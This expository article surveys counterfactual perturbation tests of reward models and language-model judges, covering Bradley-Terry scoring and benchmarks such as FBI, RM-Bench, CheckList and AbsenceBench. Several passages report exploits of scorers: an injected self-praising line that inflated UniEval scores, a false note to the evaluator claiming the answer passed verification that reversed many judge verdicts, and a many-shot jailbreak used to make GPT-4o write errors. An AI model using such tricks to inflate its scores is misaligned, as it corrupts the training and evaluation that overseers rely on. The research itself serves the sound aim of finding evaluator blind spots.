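# Counterfactual perturbation tests of reward models and language-model judges

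## What the test does and the terms it needs

A counterfactual perturbation test checks whether an automatic scorer of text responds to one quality of a response. The tester makes that quality worse, leaves the rest of the response unchanged, and compares the scores of the two versions. A lower score for the worse version suggests that the scorer is sensitive to that quality. If the score stays the same or rises, the scorer has failed to penalize a fault that a person would have minded.

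Researchers apply the test to two kinds of scorer. A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences to give a response to a prompt a numerical score. A judge is a general language model prompted to score a response or to choose the better of two. Developers use these scores as a proxy for what people want when they train language models and select outputs, but the scores may not capture everything people want.

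### Reward models and judges

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, rate each with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards responses with high ratings. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes it as the stage for language style and preferences that are hard to quantify, alongside a newer kind of training on tasks with checkable answers. Tact and discretion are trained in the preference stage because they have no checkable answers.

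*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) lists two uses of the same scores besides reinforcement learning: picking out good responses for a model to imitate, and best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Judges are used for much of this work too, and also for ranking finished models. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) notes judges' influence on public leaderboards and development decisions.

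A reward model learns from comparisons. Each one consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that the rater preferred, and a response $y^-$ that the rater rejected. The usual way to connect these choices to a score $r$ is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference a logistic function of the difference in scores:

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

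If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

Only the difference enters the formula, and this limits what a score can mean. Suppose that a constant $C(x)$, which may be different for every prompt, is added to all the scores on that prompt. Then

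$$\big(r(x,y^+) + C(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y^-) + C(x)\big) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

and every predicted preference stays the same. No number of comparisons can settle the value of $C(x)$. A score of 2.1 therefore means nothing alone, and a response with 2.1 on one prompt need not be better than a response with 1.4 on another. Nor is the score a probability that the response is correct, a misreading against which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns. Eisenstein and colleagues met the problem when they combined several reward models: a median or minimum across models makes no sense if each has its own constant. They added a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Models that learn from labels on single responses, such as toxicity ratings, do not have this free constant.

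The constant does not affect a perturbation test. Both versions of the response answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The training data did bear on differences of this kind.

Judges need no training on comparisons, and their behaviour depends on the grading prompt. Doddapaneni and colleagues distinguish three set-ups: the judge scores one response, chooses between two, or scores a response against a reference answer. Some prompts only instruct the judge to give a score, while others also include a rubric or name the dimension to grade, such as hallucination for factual questions.

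### Two senses of "unstated"

An attribute is a quality of a response that can vary, such as accuracy, discretion or length. An unstated quality is an attribute that people want but that neither the prompt nor the grading instructions mention. For example, someone who asks for a short email to clients wants it to keep other people's medical details private but does not say so.

A judge's grading instructions are its grading prompt. A reward model's are the guidelines given to its raters, but those guidelines do not fully determine the labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions, cultural context, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and gives the example of a rater who rewards a confident but wrong answer. Raters may therefore consider qualities that the guidelines leave out, or overlook qualities that they include.

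"Unstated" could also mean that the quality never varied in the training comparisons. If no pair of responses differed in discretion, the data contain no evidence about how much discretion should count. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward inference as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data can still disagree about which response is best. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models' accuracy varied by only about a percentage point on held-out data similar to the training data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies.

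A quality can vary in the data even if nobody mentions it. Length, for example, differs in nearly every pair, so a reward model can easily learn a weight for it. A quality can also be mentioned but never vary. Guidelines may require raters to reject any response that discloses a diagnosis, while none of the sampled responses contains one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) mathematically analyses an intermediate case, in which raters attend to only part of what matters and fall back on defaults for the rest, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Such a default can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The fitted reward then includes it, and the ranking of a pair reverses whenever the default outweighs the difference that the raters did attend to, so the reward can be wrong about a quality even though that quality varied in the data.

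Perturbation tests mainly concern lack of mention. A tester can read the prompt and usually the grading instructions, but developers often do not release the comparisons used to train a reward model, so a failed test does not show why the model failed. A score that does not change with the quality being tested could come from data in which that quality never varied, from raters who did not look for it, or from a model that learned the distinction badly.

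### The procedure and its measures

Most tests follow the same five steps. The work of Doddapaneni and colleagues, who tested judges, gives a concrete case of each.

1. The tester chooses an attribute and a way to make it worse. Doddapaneni and colleagues drew up 22 categories of error from known failures of language models, among them false facts, wrong units, broken chronology and ignored formatting.
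2. A person, a program or a language model edits the response. In this case GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original answers and then, with separate instructions for each category, the damaged ones.
3. Someone confirms the edit. Students compared every damaged answer with its original and sorted it as valid, invalid or undeserving of a penalty. They had reason to check: GPT-4 Turbo sometimes made a different change from the one requested, and sometimes explained an error correctly without putting it into the text.
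4. The scorer grades both versions under the same prompt. A judge that compares two responses may favour whichever stands in a certain position, so Doddapaneni and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped.
5. The tester aggregates over many pairs. Their collection holds 2,400 edited answers, of which 516 contain only changes that should not affect the score. Such control edits help to show whether a drop is due to the target attribute.

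Step 2 edits responses instead of comparing the average scores of existing accurate and inaccurate ones, because those two groups may also differ in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about sentiment. If the negative responses in a dataset also have more typos and sloppier formatting, the gap between the group averages mixes the effects of all three, and it can be large even when sentiment has no effect on the reward model's scores. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out a similar defect in benchmarks that pair a strong model's response with a weak model's response.

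Ideally, the test uses counterfactual pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt that differ only in the target attribute. Statisticians call the average score change over such pairs a treatment effect. Real edits only approximate these pairs. Any other difference between the two responses is an off-target change, which can raise or lower the score.

Three measures are common, all of them ways to express sensitivity. Write $y_i$ for the original response to prompt $x_i$ and $y_i'$ for the worse version. The mean score change over $N$ pairs is

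$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

and should be negative. It comes in the scorer's own units, which makes comparisons between scorers awkward. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, raises this about older metrics: one with a narrow range shows small deviations whatever the edit.

Another measure is the share of pairs in which the worse version scores lower, which Liu and colleagues call accuracy. Random guessing would give 50%. The measure doesn't depend on the size of the change, so a drop of 0.01 counts as much as a drop of 3.

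Ties are common when judges give whole-number grades, and testers often report the share left unchanged, which is the proportion of damaged responses that receive the same grade as the original. For a judge that picks between two responses, Doddapaneni and colleagues instead count how often it fails to pick the original. Reward models output decimals and seldom tie exactly, so the share left unchanged is not very informative for them.

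The mean score change and the share of pairs in which the worse version scores lower can disagree. If the score falls by 3 in one of ten pairs and rises by 0.1 in the other nine, the mean change is −0.21, which looks like mild sensitivity, but the worse version scores lower in only one pair.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a publicly available reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. This pair still counts as a success if the measure is the share of worse versions that score lower. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66, higher than the correct sentence.

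### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a manager asks a language model for an email to clients about a colleague's absence. The prompt gives the colleague's return date and, as background, a note from her that mentions her diagnosis. Neither the prompt nor the guidelines for the reward model's raters mention privacy or the safety of other people. The tester makes three separate edits to one good draft. The scores below are invented, and the last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to them.

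| Version of the email | Score | Change | Implied chance that a rater prefers the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 2.1 | – | – |
| Wrong return date | 1.4 | −0.7 | 67% |
| Colleague's diagnosis revealed | 2.3 | +0.2 | 45% |
| Advice to stack her parcels against the neighbour's fire exit | 2.0 | −0.1 | 52% |

The wrong date lowers the reward model's score for this draft by 0.7, and a lower score is the right response to an error. This result does not show that the model is sensitive to accuracy in general. The prompt contains the correct date, so a simple mismatch between prompt and response could explain the drop, and a false statement about something the prompt leaves out might not lower the score at all.

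The edit that reveals the diagnosis raises the score by 0.2. Whatever caused the rise, if these two drafts were the only candidates in a best-of-n selection, the clients would read about the colleague's illness. But the rise does not show that the reward model favours disclosure, because the edited email is also longer and more specific, and it may sound warmer. The model could penalise the disclosure but give a larger bonus for the added detail. To separate these effects, the tester would need an edit that adds a harmless detail of the same length.

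The fire exit result is the hardest of the three to interpret. The score falls, so the pair counts towards the share of worse versions that score lower. But the drop is only 0.1, which might be the effect of adding any sentence, and control edits are needed to check this. All four drafts answer the same prompt, so their scores can be compared, and the dangerous draft scores 0.6 higher than the one with the wrong date. The reward model therefore ranks the two errors in the opposite order from most people, who would rather send clients a wrong date than block a neighbour's way out of a fire.

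The mean change over the three edits is −0.2, and the worse version scores lower in two cases out of three. Both summaries look respectable, but neither shows that the disclosure failed to lower the score, so it helps to report results by attribute. No summary of these three edits can show how the score would be affected by a fault the tester did not think of, such as a promise to the clients that the company cannot keep.

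### Where the method comes from

The approach is older than its use on reward models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed CheckList, a scheme and software tool for testing language-processing models by their behaviour alone. The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which is used when a program's correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks how the output changes. In CheckList, an invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a particular direction. Both work on unlabelled data because they only compare the outputs before and after the change.

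Their main example was sentiment analysis of tweets to airlines. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive, and they counted a failure if the score rose by more than 0.1. Google's commercial service failed on 34.6% of tweets with such additions, and Microsoft's on 0.8%. Switching locations changed Google's prediction in 20.8% of cases. These systems date from 2019 and the figures are of historical interest, but the test design is still used. A perturbation test of a reward model is a directional expectation test on a quality score, and a control edit is an invariance test.

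Metrics for generated text came next. These are formulas or small models that grade a translation, a summary or a line of dialogue, often by its similarity to a reference text. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, wrote 34 templates for edits, each aimed at one criterion such as fluency or factual correctness, and ran them on 25 metrics across six tasks. They also asked how far the score ought to fall, a question that CheckList's directional tests leave open. Fifteen annotators rated the damage done by each template, and the study compared their verdict with the metric's:

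$$s = \big(h(\hat p) - h(p)\big) - \big(f(\hat p) - f(p)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the original text, $\hat p$ the edited one, $h$ the human score and $f$ the metric's score, both scaled from 0 to 1. If people take off 0.8 for an inserted "not" and the metric takes off 0.1, then $s$ is −0.7, and the metric has under-reacted. The human figure is averaged for each template, not each sentence, so it is approximate, but the large gaps are still hard to dismiss. BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, which had been among the metrics that correlated best with human ratings, under-reacted to negations, changed names and changed numbers in translations. In dialogue, no metric reacted when a real answer was replaced with a request to repeat the question, although the annotators penalized this heavily.

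In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged a copy of each text in a human-written set and failed a metric if the damaged set as a whole did not score worse than the clean one. The same rule extends to degrees of damage, so a summary that has lost 20% of its text should rank below one that has lost 10%.

One test of MAUVE, a metric that compares a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human-written ones, replaced ten consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) in each text with random ones. This cut the score by 99.4% when the random tokens were at the end of the texts, but by only 1.3% when they were at the beginning. MAUVE represents each text using the final position of a language model, by default GPT-2, which attends mostly to the words just before that position. When RoBERTa was used instead,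 the score fell sharply wherever the random tokens were. A tester who had changed only the endings would have passed the default version. A test suite's coverage, the range of cases it samples, therefore has to include different forms and positions of the same fault as well as different faults.

He and colleagues also found that they could inflate scores from UniEval, which grades summaries by the probability that a language model answers "yes" to questions about them. They replaced the summary with a line in which they called the text itself coherent, consistent and relevant. It scored 0.905 overall, against 0.864 for the human-written summaries.

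By 2024 Doddapaneni and colleagues had applied the approach to language models as judges, saying they modeled their work on CheckList and the study by Sai and colleagues. Researchers have also continued to work on metrics. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses language models to damage texts at six levels, from 0 to 5, and checks seven metrics, including BLEURT and BERTScore, against these levels instead of human ratings. The prompt has to describe every level, and the study used only six because finer levels are hard to define without overlap.

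## Experiments that insert factual and reasoning errors

A false date or a wrong sum is convenient to insert because a tester can confirm that the response got worse by checking it against a known answer. Graders also tend to look for accuracy even when their instructions don't mention it, so a scorer can reasonably be expected to penalise these errors. When the score does not fall, it is hard to tell whether the scorer cannot recognise the error or gives it little weight.

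### FBI and its 2,400 edited answers

Doddapaneni and colleagues built the FBI benchmark from 500 prompts covering factual questions, reasoning problems, long-form writing and requests with explicit constraints. Of the 483 factual edits, 69 delete a fact. The others change "electricity" to "magnetism" or 1987 to 1887, swap one named place for another, negate a statement or add a false one. The 494 reasoning edits make 2 + 3 equal 6, miscopy a number from the question, use 2πr where the problem needs πr², or change only the final answer. Another 907 edits damage the writing or make the answer violate an instruction, and the rest are control edits.

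Five judges graded these answers, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading. Much stronger judges have since replaced them, so the error rates are out of date, but the comparison between grading prompts is still useful.

When the judge scores a single answer, a miss is an unchanged score. When it compares two answers, a miss is a failure to pick the original. When it has the original as a reference answer, a miss is a perfect score for the damaged version. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo's grade or verdict did not reflect the edit, which should be low for errors and high for control edits.

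| Grading prompt | Factual errors | Reasoning errors | Control edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 67% | 22% | 83% |
| Score and explanation | 54% | 25% | 71% |
| The same, with a rubric | 73% | 33% | 96% |
| The same, with the quality named | 74% | 43% | 96% |
| The same, with both | 76% | 37% | 97% |
| Choice between two, with explanation | 46% | 35% | 74% |
| The same, with the quality named | 44% | 27% | 71% |
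| Score against a reference answer | 11% | 4% | 63% |

When prompted for a score and an explanation, GPT-4 Turbo gave 54% of the answers with inserted factual errors the same score as the originals. Claude 3 Opus did so for 84% and Llama-3-70B for 95%. All three did better on reasoning errors, of which GPT-4 Turbo missed only a quarter. This is probably partly because a wrong sum often contradicts other figures in the same answer, while a wrong year may be consistent with everything else in it.

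### What naming the quality bought

Doddapaneni and colleagues tried telling the judge what to look for, using "axis" prompts that name the dimension to grade, such as hallucination. In single-answer scoring, these prompts seemed to make the judge miss more errors. The share of factual errors that left the score unchanged rose from 54% with the plain prompt to 74%, and the share of reasoning errors rose from 25% to 43%. In pairwise comparison, the axis prompts did slightly better than the plain prompt on factual errors and clearly better on reasoning errors.

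With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo changed its single-answer score for 46% of factual errors and 29% of harmless control edits. With the axis prompt, the figures were 26% and 4%. Subtracting the rate for harmless edits as background noise gives 17% for factual errors with the plain prompt and 22% with the axis prompt. For reasoning errors, the same subtraction gives 46% and 53%. This suggests that the axis prompt made the scores steadier without making the judge less sensitive to errors. In pairwise comparison, the corrected figures for factual errors are 28% with the plain prompt and 27% with the axis prompt.

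This correction is rough because the control edits come from all four kinds of prompt, many of them paraphrase a whole answer instead of changing one word, and a score can change without falling. But it still shows that the rise from 54% to 74% is weak evidence that naming a quality does harm.

The scoring scale is another reason for doubt. The prompts with a rubric used a scale of 1 to 3, where one point is half the range. A judge can notice an error and still not consider it serious enough to lower the score that much. When Doddapaneni and colleagues widened the scale to 1 to 5, the judge missed slightly fewer errors. The axis prompt without a rubric produced almost the same figures as the rubric prompts, with 96% of harmless edits leaving the score unchanged. A short scale would tend to keep scores unchanged whether or not the judge noticed the edits.

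The FBI results suggest that naming the quality in the judge's prompt helped little, but they may understate how much it could help with a quality the judge might not otherwise consider. A judge grading the answer to a factual question probably considers accuracy anyway, so the word "hallucination" adds little to the instruction. Naming privacy might change the grading more, but FBI has no category of that kind.

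### When a strict judge looks like a good one

Providing the reference answer made a much larger difference than any wording did. When GPT-4 Turbo could compare the answers with the original, it gave a perfect score to only 11% of those with factual errors.

Llama-3-70B withheld full marks from 99% of the wrong answers, but also from 87% of the harmless control edits, so its grade was a weak indicator of whether an answer contained an error. Doddapaneni and colleagues read some of its verdicts and found that it rarely gave a perfect score to anything when it had a reference. GPT-4 Turbo separated the two groups far better, withholding full marks from 89% of the wrong answers and 37% of the harmless ones.

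Prometheus 2 did worst, giving full marks to 62% of the answers with factual errors but only 38% of the harmless control edits. Ranking by missed errors alone would wrongly put Llama-3-70B first, as the control edits show.

### Errors set against style in RM-Bench

RM-Bench, from Liu and colleagues, applies the idea to reward models by testing whether a correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one that looks better. They tested nearly 40 models on it in 2024.

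The researchers made the errors in two ways. For general questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and then they used a many-shot jailbreak to make it insert factual mistakes. This technique fills a long prompt with examples of a model doing what it would normally refuse to do. Annotators checked that the first answer was right and the second wrong, and dropped the prompt if either check failed, which left fewer than 200 of the 519 prompts. For mathematics and programming, GPT-4o answered the same problem repeatedly, and the researchers kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed it.

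The mathematics and programming pairs contain natural errors instead of inserted ones. These pairs are realistic, but their two answers may approach the problem differently, so they are not close to counterfactual pairs. The benchmark's safety part compares refusals with answers and does not test errors, but it still counts towards the average.

GPT-4o then produced three versions of every answer: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each correct version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, which the benchmark sorts into three levels:

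- easy, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style
- normal, where both have the same style
- hard, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best models at the time, picked the correct answer in 70.1% of all comparisons. Nemotron-340B-Reward, which has more than 40 times as many parameters, scored 69.5%. At the hard level, where the wrong answer had more detail and better formatting than the correct one, state-of-the-art accuracy was 46.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

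The normal level does not remove every difference in style. On the general questions, the detailed answers in plain text average 406 tokens when wrong and 351 when correct, and those in Markdown average 489 and 423. A reward model that favours length would therefore lose points even though the two answers nominally share a style.

Liu and colleagues also report that a reward model's RM-Bench score correlates strongly with the performance of language models trained against it with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. This supports using the benchmark to choose between reward models, but it does not show which part of the benchmark accounts for the correlation. Resisting a bias toward longer responses may matter as much to the trained model's performance as detecting subtle errors.

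### Edits made by rule

FBI and the general questions in RM-Bench used a language model to write the errors and people to check them. When a program can verify an answer, a fixed rule can insert the error, and no person needs to check it.

The main experiment in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trained a small language model with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, claims the small model's answer as its own. The small model became more accurate at all four tasks, even though accuracy was not part of the reward. To find out why, the study took 100 correct answers from each task and inserted errors by rule. The rule replaced the final letter of multiple-choice answers with a wrong one and added 1 to the final number of arithmetic answers. In programs it changed one operator or constant, for example from "equal" to "not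 equal", and in database queries it changed one component, such as the sort order. It went through a fixed list of candidate edits and kept the first that the checking program confirmed was valid but incorrect.

The table also includes a comparison of unedited answers. For questions that the small model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, the last column shows how often the correct answers had a higher average reward than the incorrect ones.

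| Task | Correct version scored higher than edited version | Right answers scored higher than natural wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 91.5% | 71.4% |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0% | 83.0% |
| Programs | 95.0% | 78.1% |
| Database queries | 100.0% | 89.5% |

The edit lowered a claim's probability by a geometric mean factor of about 3.5 in the multiple-choice task and about 70 for database queries. As a control, adding a harmless line at the top of the answer changed the probability by a factor of about 2.

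The inserted errors were easier to detect than the natural ones in every task. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, since natural answers also vary in length and wording. But the study suggests a reason why the inserted errors might be too easy. In the multiple-choice and arithmetic tasks, the rule changes only the last line. If the working arrives at 796 but the last line gives 797, a scorer can reject the response for contradicting itself without solving the problem. A model that has misunderstood a problem tends to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

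Two more limits apply. Some edits to the queries were not small. When no component could be flipped effectively, the rule added a clause that makes the query return nothing (30 cases) or replaced the whole query (one case). The score is also not a quality rating. For three of the four tasks, DeepSeek was instructed to judge only whether it had written the answer itself, not whether the answer was good in general. Correctness was therefore an unstated quality, but the score was still sensitive to it, probably because DeepSeek usually answers such questions correctly and a wrong answer looks like someone else's.

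Rules can also be used to edit text that no program can verify, but the label is then less certain. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) changes the numbers in a reference answer by random amounts and assumes that the result is worse. This only requires finding digits, so it works in any language that uses them. KC applied this edit and four others, such as shuffling sentences, to ten reference answers in each of four languages, and tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. Across all five edits, the judge preferred the reference in 81.5% of its decided comparisons in English and 66% in Swahili. KC reports no separate figure for corrupted numbers. KC notes that the edits are deliberately crude and leave out "soft factual errors" and fluent fabrications, the kind a well-trained language model is most likely to produce.

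### How current judges do

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 18 current judges. Four write text: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. The other 14 are decision models, which answer a multiple-choice or yes/no question with a probability. They are fast and cheap because they produce no text.

One test uses CALM, a collection of edited answers that Ye and colleagues released in 2024. Each item pairs a better answer with a worse one. In the fallacy set, the better answer contains added flawed reasoning, so a reliable judge should switch to the other answer. Four decision models (Jev 1.14, pplx-decider 1.2, pplx-flash and Clef-flash) did so 95% to 98% of the time. Among the judges that write text, Haiku 5.5 switched 97% of the time, Opus 5.5 93%, and GPT-5.6 89% without reasoning and 90% with it.

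Those figures are much better than GPT-4 Turbo's, but the test was easier in two respects. Every judge received instructions that put "correctness of facts, reasoning and any final answer" first, so accuracy was a stated criterion. The judges also saw two answers side by side. Kev-4B, a small decision model, moved away from the fallacy in 97% of cases when it chose between two answers, but in only 74% when it scored each answer separately, as reward models do, and 69% when it worked through a checklist for each.

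Reading these figures as detection rates has a more serious problem. CALM also contains versions of the better answer with the same content but an angry, fearful or sad tone. The next table shows how often each kind of edit changed the judge's verdict. Only the edits in the first column should change it.

| Judge | Fallacy added | Angry tone | Fearful tone | Sad tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, choosing between two | 97% | 60% | 86% | 93% |
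| Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 69% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 89% | 91% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 90% | 86% | 78% | 69% |
| Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 93% | 91% | 71% | 58% |

GPT-5.6 without reasoning stopped preferring the better answer slightly more often when it was given an angry tone than when it was given a fallacy. For Opus 5.5, the two rates were nearly the same. Subramanian had both models compare each rewrite with its original, and the results hardly changed when only the rewrites that both had passed were counted, so damage to the content does not explain them. A judge that drops an answer containing an added fallacy may therefore be responding to the bad reasoning, or partly to the answer reading less well. The test did not include a neutral rewrite of the better answer, which would help to separate these two explanations.

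Some inserted falsehoods improve an answer's chances. When the worse answer gained an invented book or web reference, the four judges that write text changed their verdict in 27% to 33% of cases. Decision models were somewhat less susceptible to invented references, but several were much more susceptible to an appended false note to the evaluator that the response had passed verification. The note reversed up to 49% of their correct verdicts, compared with at most 2.3% for the judges that write text.

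The same study also reports results on errors that nobody inserted on purpose. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers to a hard question is correct, Haiku 5.5 chose correctly in 70% of cases, GPT-5.6 in 84% without reasoning and 93% with it, and Opus 5.5 in 95%. Subramanian also cites Li and colleagues' figure of 93% for GPT-6. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, where the judge must pick the best of four answers, Haiku 5.5 scored 86% and Opus 5.5 scored 94%.

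Newer judges also do much better on RM-Bench. GPT-5.6 without reasoning got 84% of the hard comparisons right and Haiku 5.5 got 71%, while the leading reward model of 2024 scored below chance. These results are not directly comparable, because the new judges received both answers together and instructions not to reward length or formatting. Even with those instructions, GPT-5.6's accuracy was about 9 points lower on the hard level than on the easy level, and Haiku 5.5's was 15 points lower.

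Strong current judges therefore catch most factual and reasoning errors when they are instructed to judge correctness and have time to reason. None of these results shows how they treat a small error in a long, otherwise excellent answer when the instructions do not mention accuracy.

### Missing knowledge and missing weight

A scorer may penalise an error too little because it failed to recognise the error or because it gave the error too little weight, and these failures need different remedies. A reference answer may help a judge that cannot detect a wrong treaty date, but a judge that detects the wrong date and barely lowers the score needs different instructions or training.

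One way to check whether a judge lacks knowledge is to give it more time to work out the answer and change nothing else. Subramanian did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, and its accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 66% without reasoning to 84% with it. The grading rules gave correctness the same importance both times, so the most natural explanation is that the model couldn't tell which answer was right without reasoning. The rise from 84% to 93% in GPT-5.6 supports this explanation.

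Giving the judge a reference answer often has a larger effect, but the evidence is less clear. A reference raised Kev-4B from 67% to 88% on JudgeBench, but the question in the prompt also changed from which response is better to whether the final answer agrees with the reference. The judge therefore gained knowledge and also had to consider only the final answer. This second change explains why style stopped mattering on RM-Bench. Kev-4B did 26 points worse at the hard level than at the easy level when it chose between two answers, but about 2 points better at the hard level than at the easy level when it had a reference.

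To show that a judge gave no weight to an error, a test must show that the judge recognised it. Doddapaneni and colleagues looked for this evidence in their judges' explanations. When an answer with an inserted error received the same score as the original, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo check whether the explanation reported any mistake. Some explanations did, so the judge had described a mistake without lowering the score. Most did not, which suggests that failure to notice errors was the larger problem in 2024. The check counted any reported mistake, even one that was not in the answer, so it may overstate how often the judges found the inserted error.

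A judge may notice an error but not penalize it because the scale has no room for small deductions. Subramanian had judges score 16 answers to the same question, some right and some wrong. On a scale of 1 to 6, between 10 and 15 of the 16 answers typically shared the top score, and the answer that Opus 5.5 ranked first was correct for 67% of prompts. On a scale of 1 to 100, it was correct for 91%. The judge and the grading rules were the same, so much of the apparent indifference to errors came from the score format, although the second prompt also told the judge to use the whole range.

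The style levels of RM-Bench also help show whether a model failed to recognise an error or gave more weight to style, even for reward models, which give no explanations. If a model prefers the correct answer when both have the same style, it can recognise at least some of the errors. If it switches to the wrong answer when that answer has better formatting, the formatting outweighed the error. On the full benchmark, the accuracy of pplx-decider 1.2 was 84% with equal styles and 73% when style favoured the wrong answer. A lack of factual knowledge cannot explain the 11-point drop, because the questions and errors are the same in both conditions.

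A small score drop on a single pair does not show why the reward model barely penalized the error. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the model may not have represented the difference between superposition and entanglement, or it may have represented the difference but given it almost no weight. The tester could put the correct fact in the prompt and repeat the comparison. If the score then falls sharply, the model probably lacked the knowledge, but if the score still hardly moves, the model more likely gives too little weight to accuracy.

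## Experiments that remove content

An answer about a painkiller can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the warning not to take it with alcohol. Responses fail many unstated requirements through omissions like this, because people who want a warning or a relevant fact seldom think to ask for it. Experimenters can test whether a reward model or judge penalizes such omissions by deleting the relevant content from a response.

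Results from inserted errors may not apply to deletions. A scorer can compare a wrong date with the prompt or with its own knowledge, but a deletion leaves only correct text, so the scorer has to work out what is missing. Removed facts make up too little of FBI's factual category for the overall rates to be good evidence about deletions.

### Missing lines in AbsenceBench

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave 14 language models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. A short program could do this perfectly. They scored the models by F1, which penalises both overlooking deleted lines and wrongly reporting lines as missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes.

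Fu and colleagues then inserted foreign lines at the same rate instead of deleting lines. Three models scored about 99% on the poems and at least 86% on the code, compared with 29% to 74% across both kinds of text when lines were deleted. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between the two tasks, because the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and would look out of place in a poem or a program even to a reader without the original.

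Their proposed explanation is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of its input. Attention assigns a weight to each position in the text, and a deleted line has no position. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at every gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. This fits the explanation, but the marker would probably help whatever the cause, because it reveals the number and location of the gaps, which is a large part of the task.

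The scores are out of date because they come from models of mid-2025. But the models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which matters for perturbation tests because a counterfactual pair usually differs by a single omission.

### Building clinical notes with a known gap

A judge usually has a harder task than the models in AbsenceBench, since it has no complete version to compare with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied judges that look for problems in doctors' notes drafted by AI scribes from recorded consultations. The judge reads both the transcript and the note. In published audits, omissions make up 54% to 86% of scribes' errors, but the share depends heavily on how the auditors count. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found a share of only 23% in their own audit of three commercial scribes.

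A test of these judges requires notes that are certain to lack a known fact. Fox and colleagues built the answer key from transcripts instead of using clinicians' notes as the standard, because a model that audited 98 of those notes against their transcripts flagged at least one material discrepancy in every note.

A language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and gave a supporting quotation for each fact. Three more model calls checked for unsupported facts, for clinically trivial or missing facts, and for information that could not have come from the transcript. Fox and colleagues tested this step on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. Models then used the lists of facts to repair the clinicians' notes. Each repaired note served as the undamaged version to compare with the damaged versions made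 from it, although 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check for completeness and accuracy.

Two models from different families graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. Losing a critical fact, such as a drug allergy, could change treatment or create a safety risk. Losing a supporting fact weakens the record, and losing a peripheral one has no plausible clinical consequence. Where the graders disagreed, the benchmark takes the lower grade. Such grades are unstable without written definitions. Two models that graded the same items without a rubric reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a rubric.

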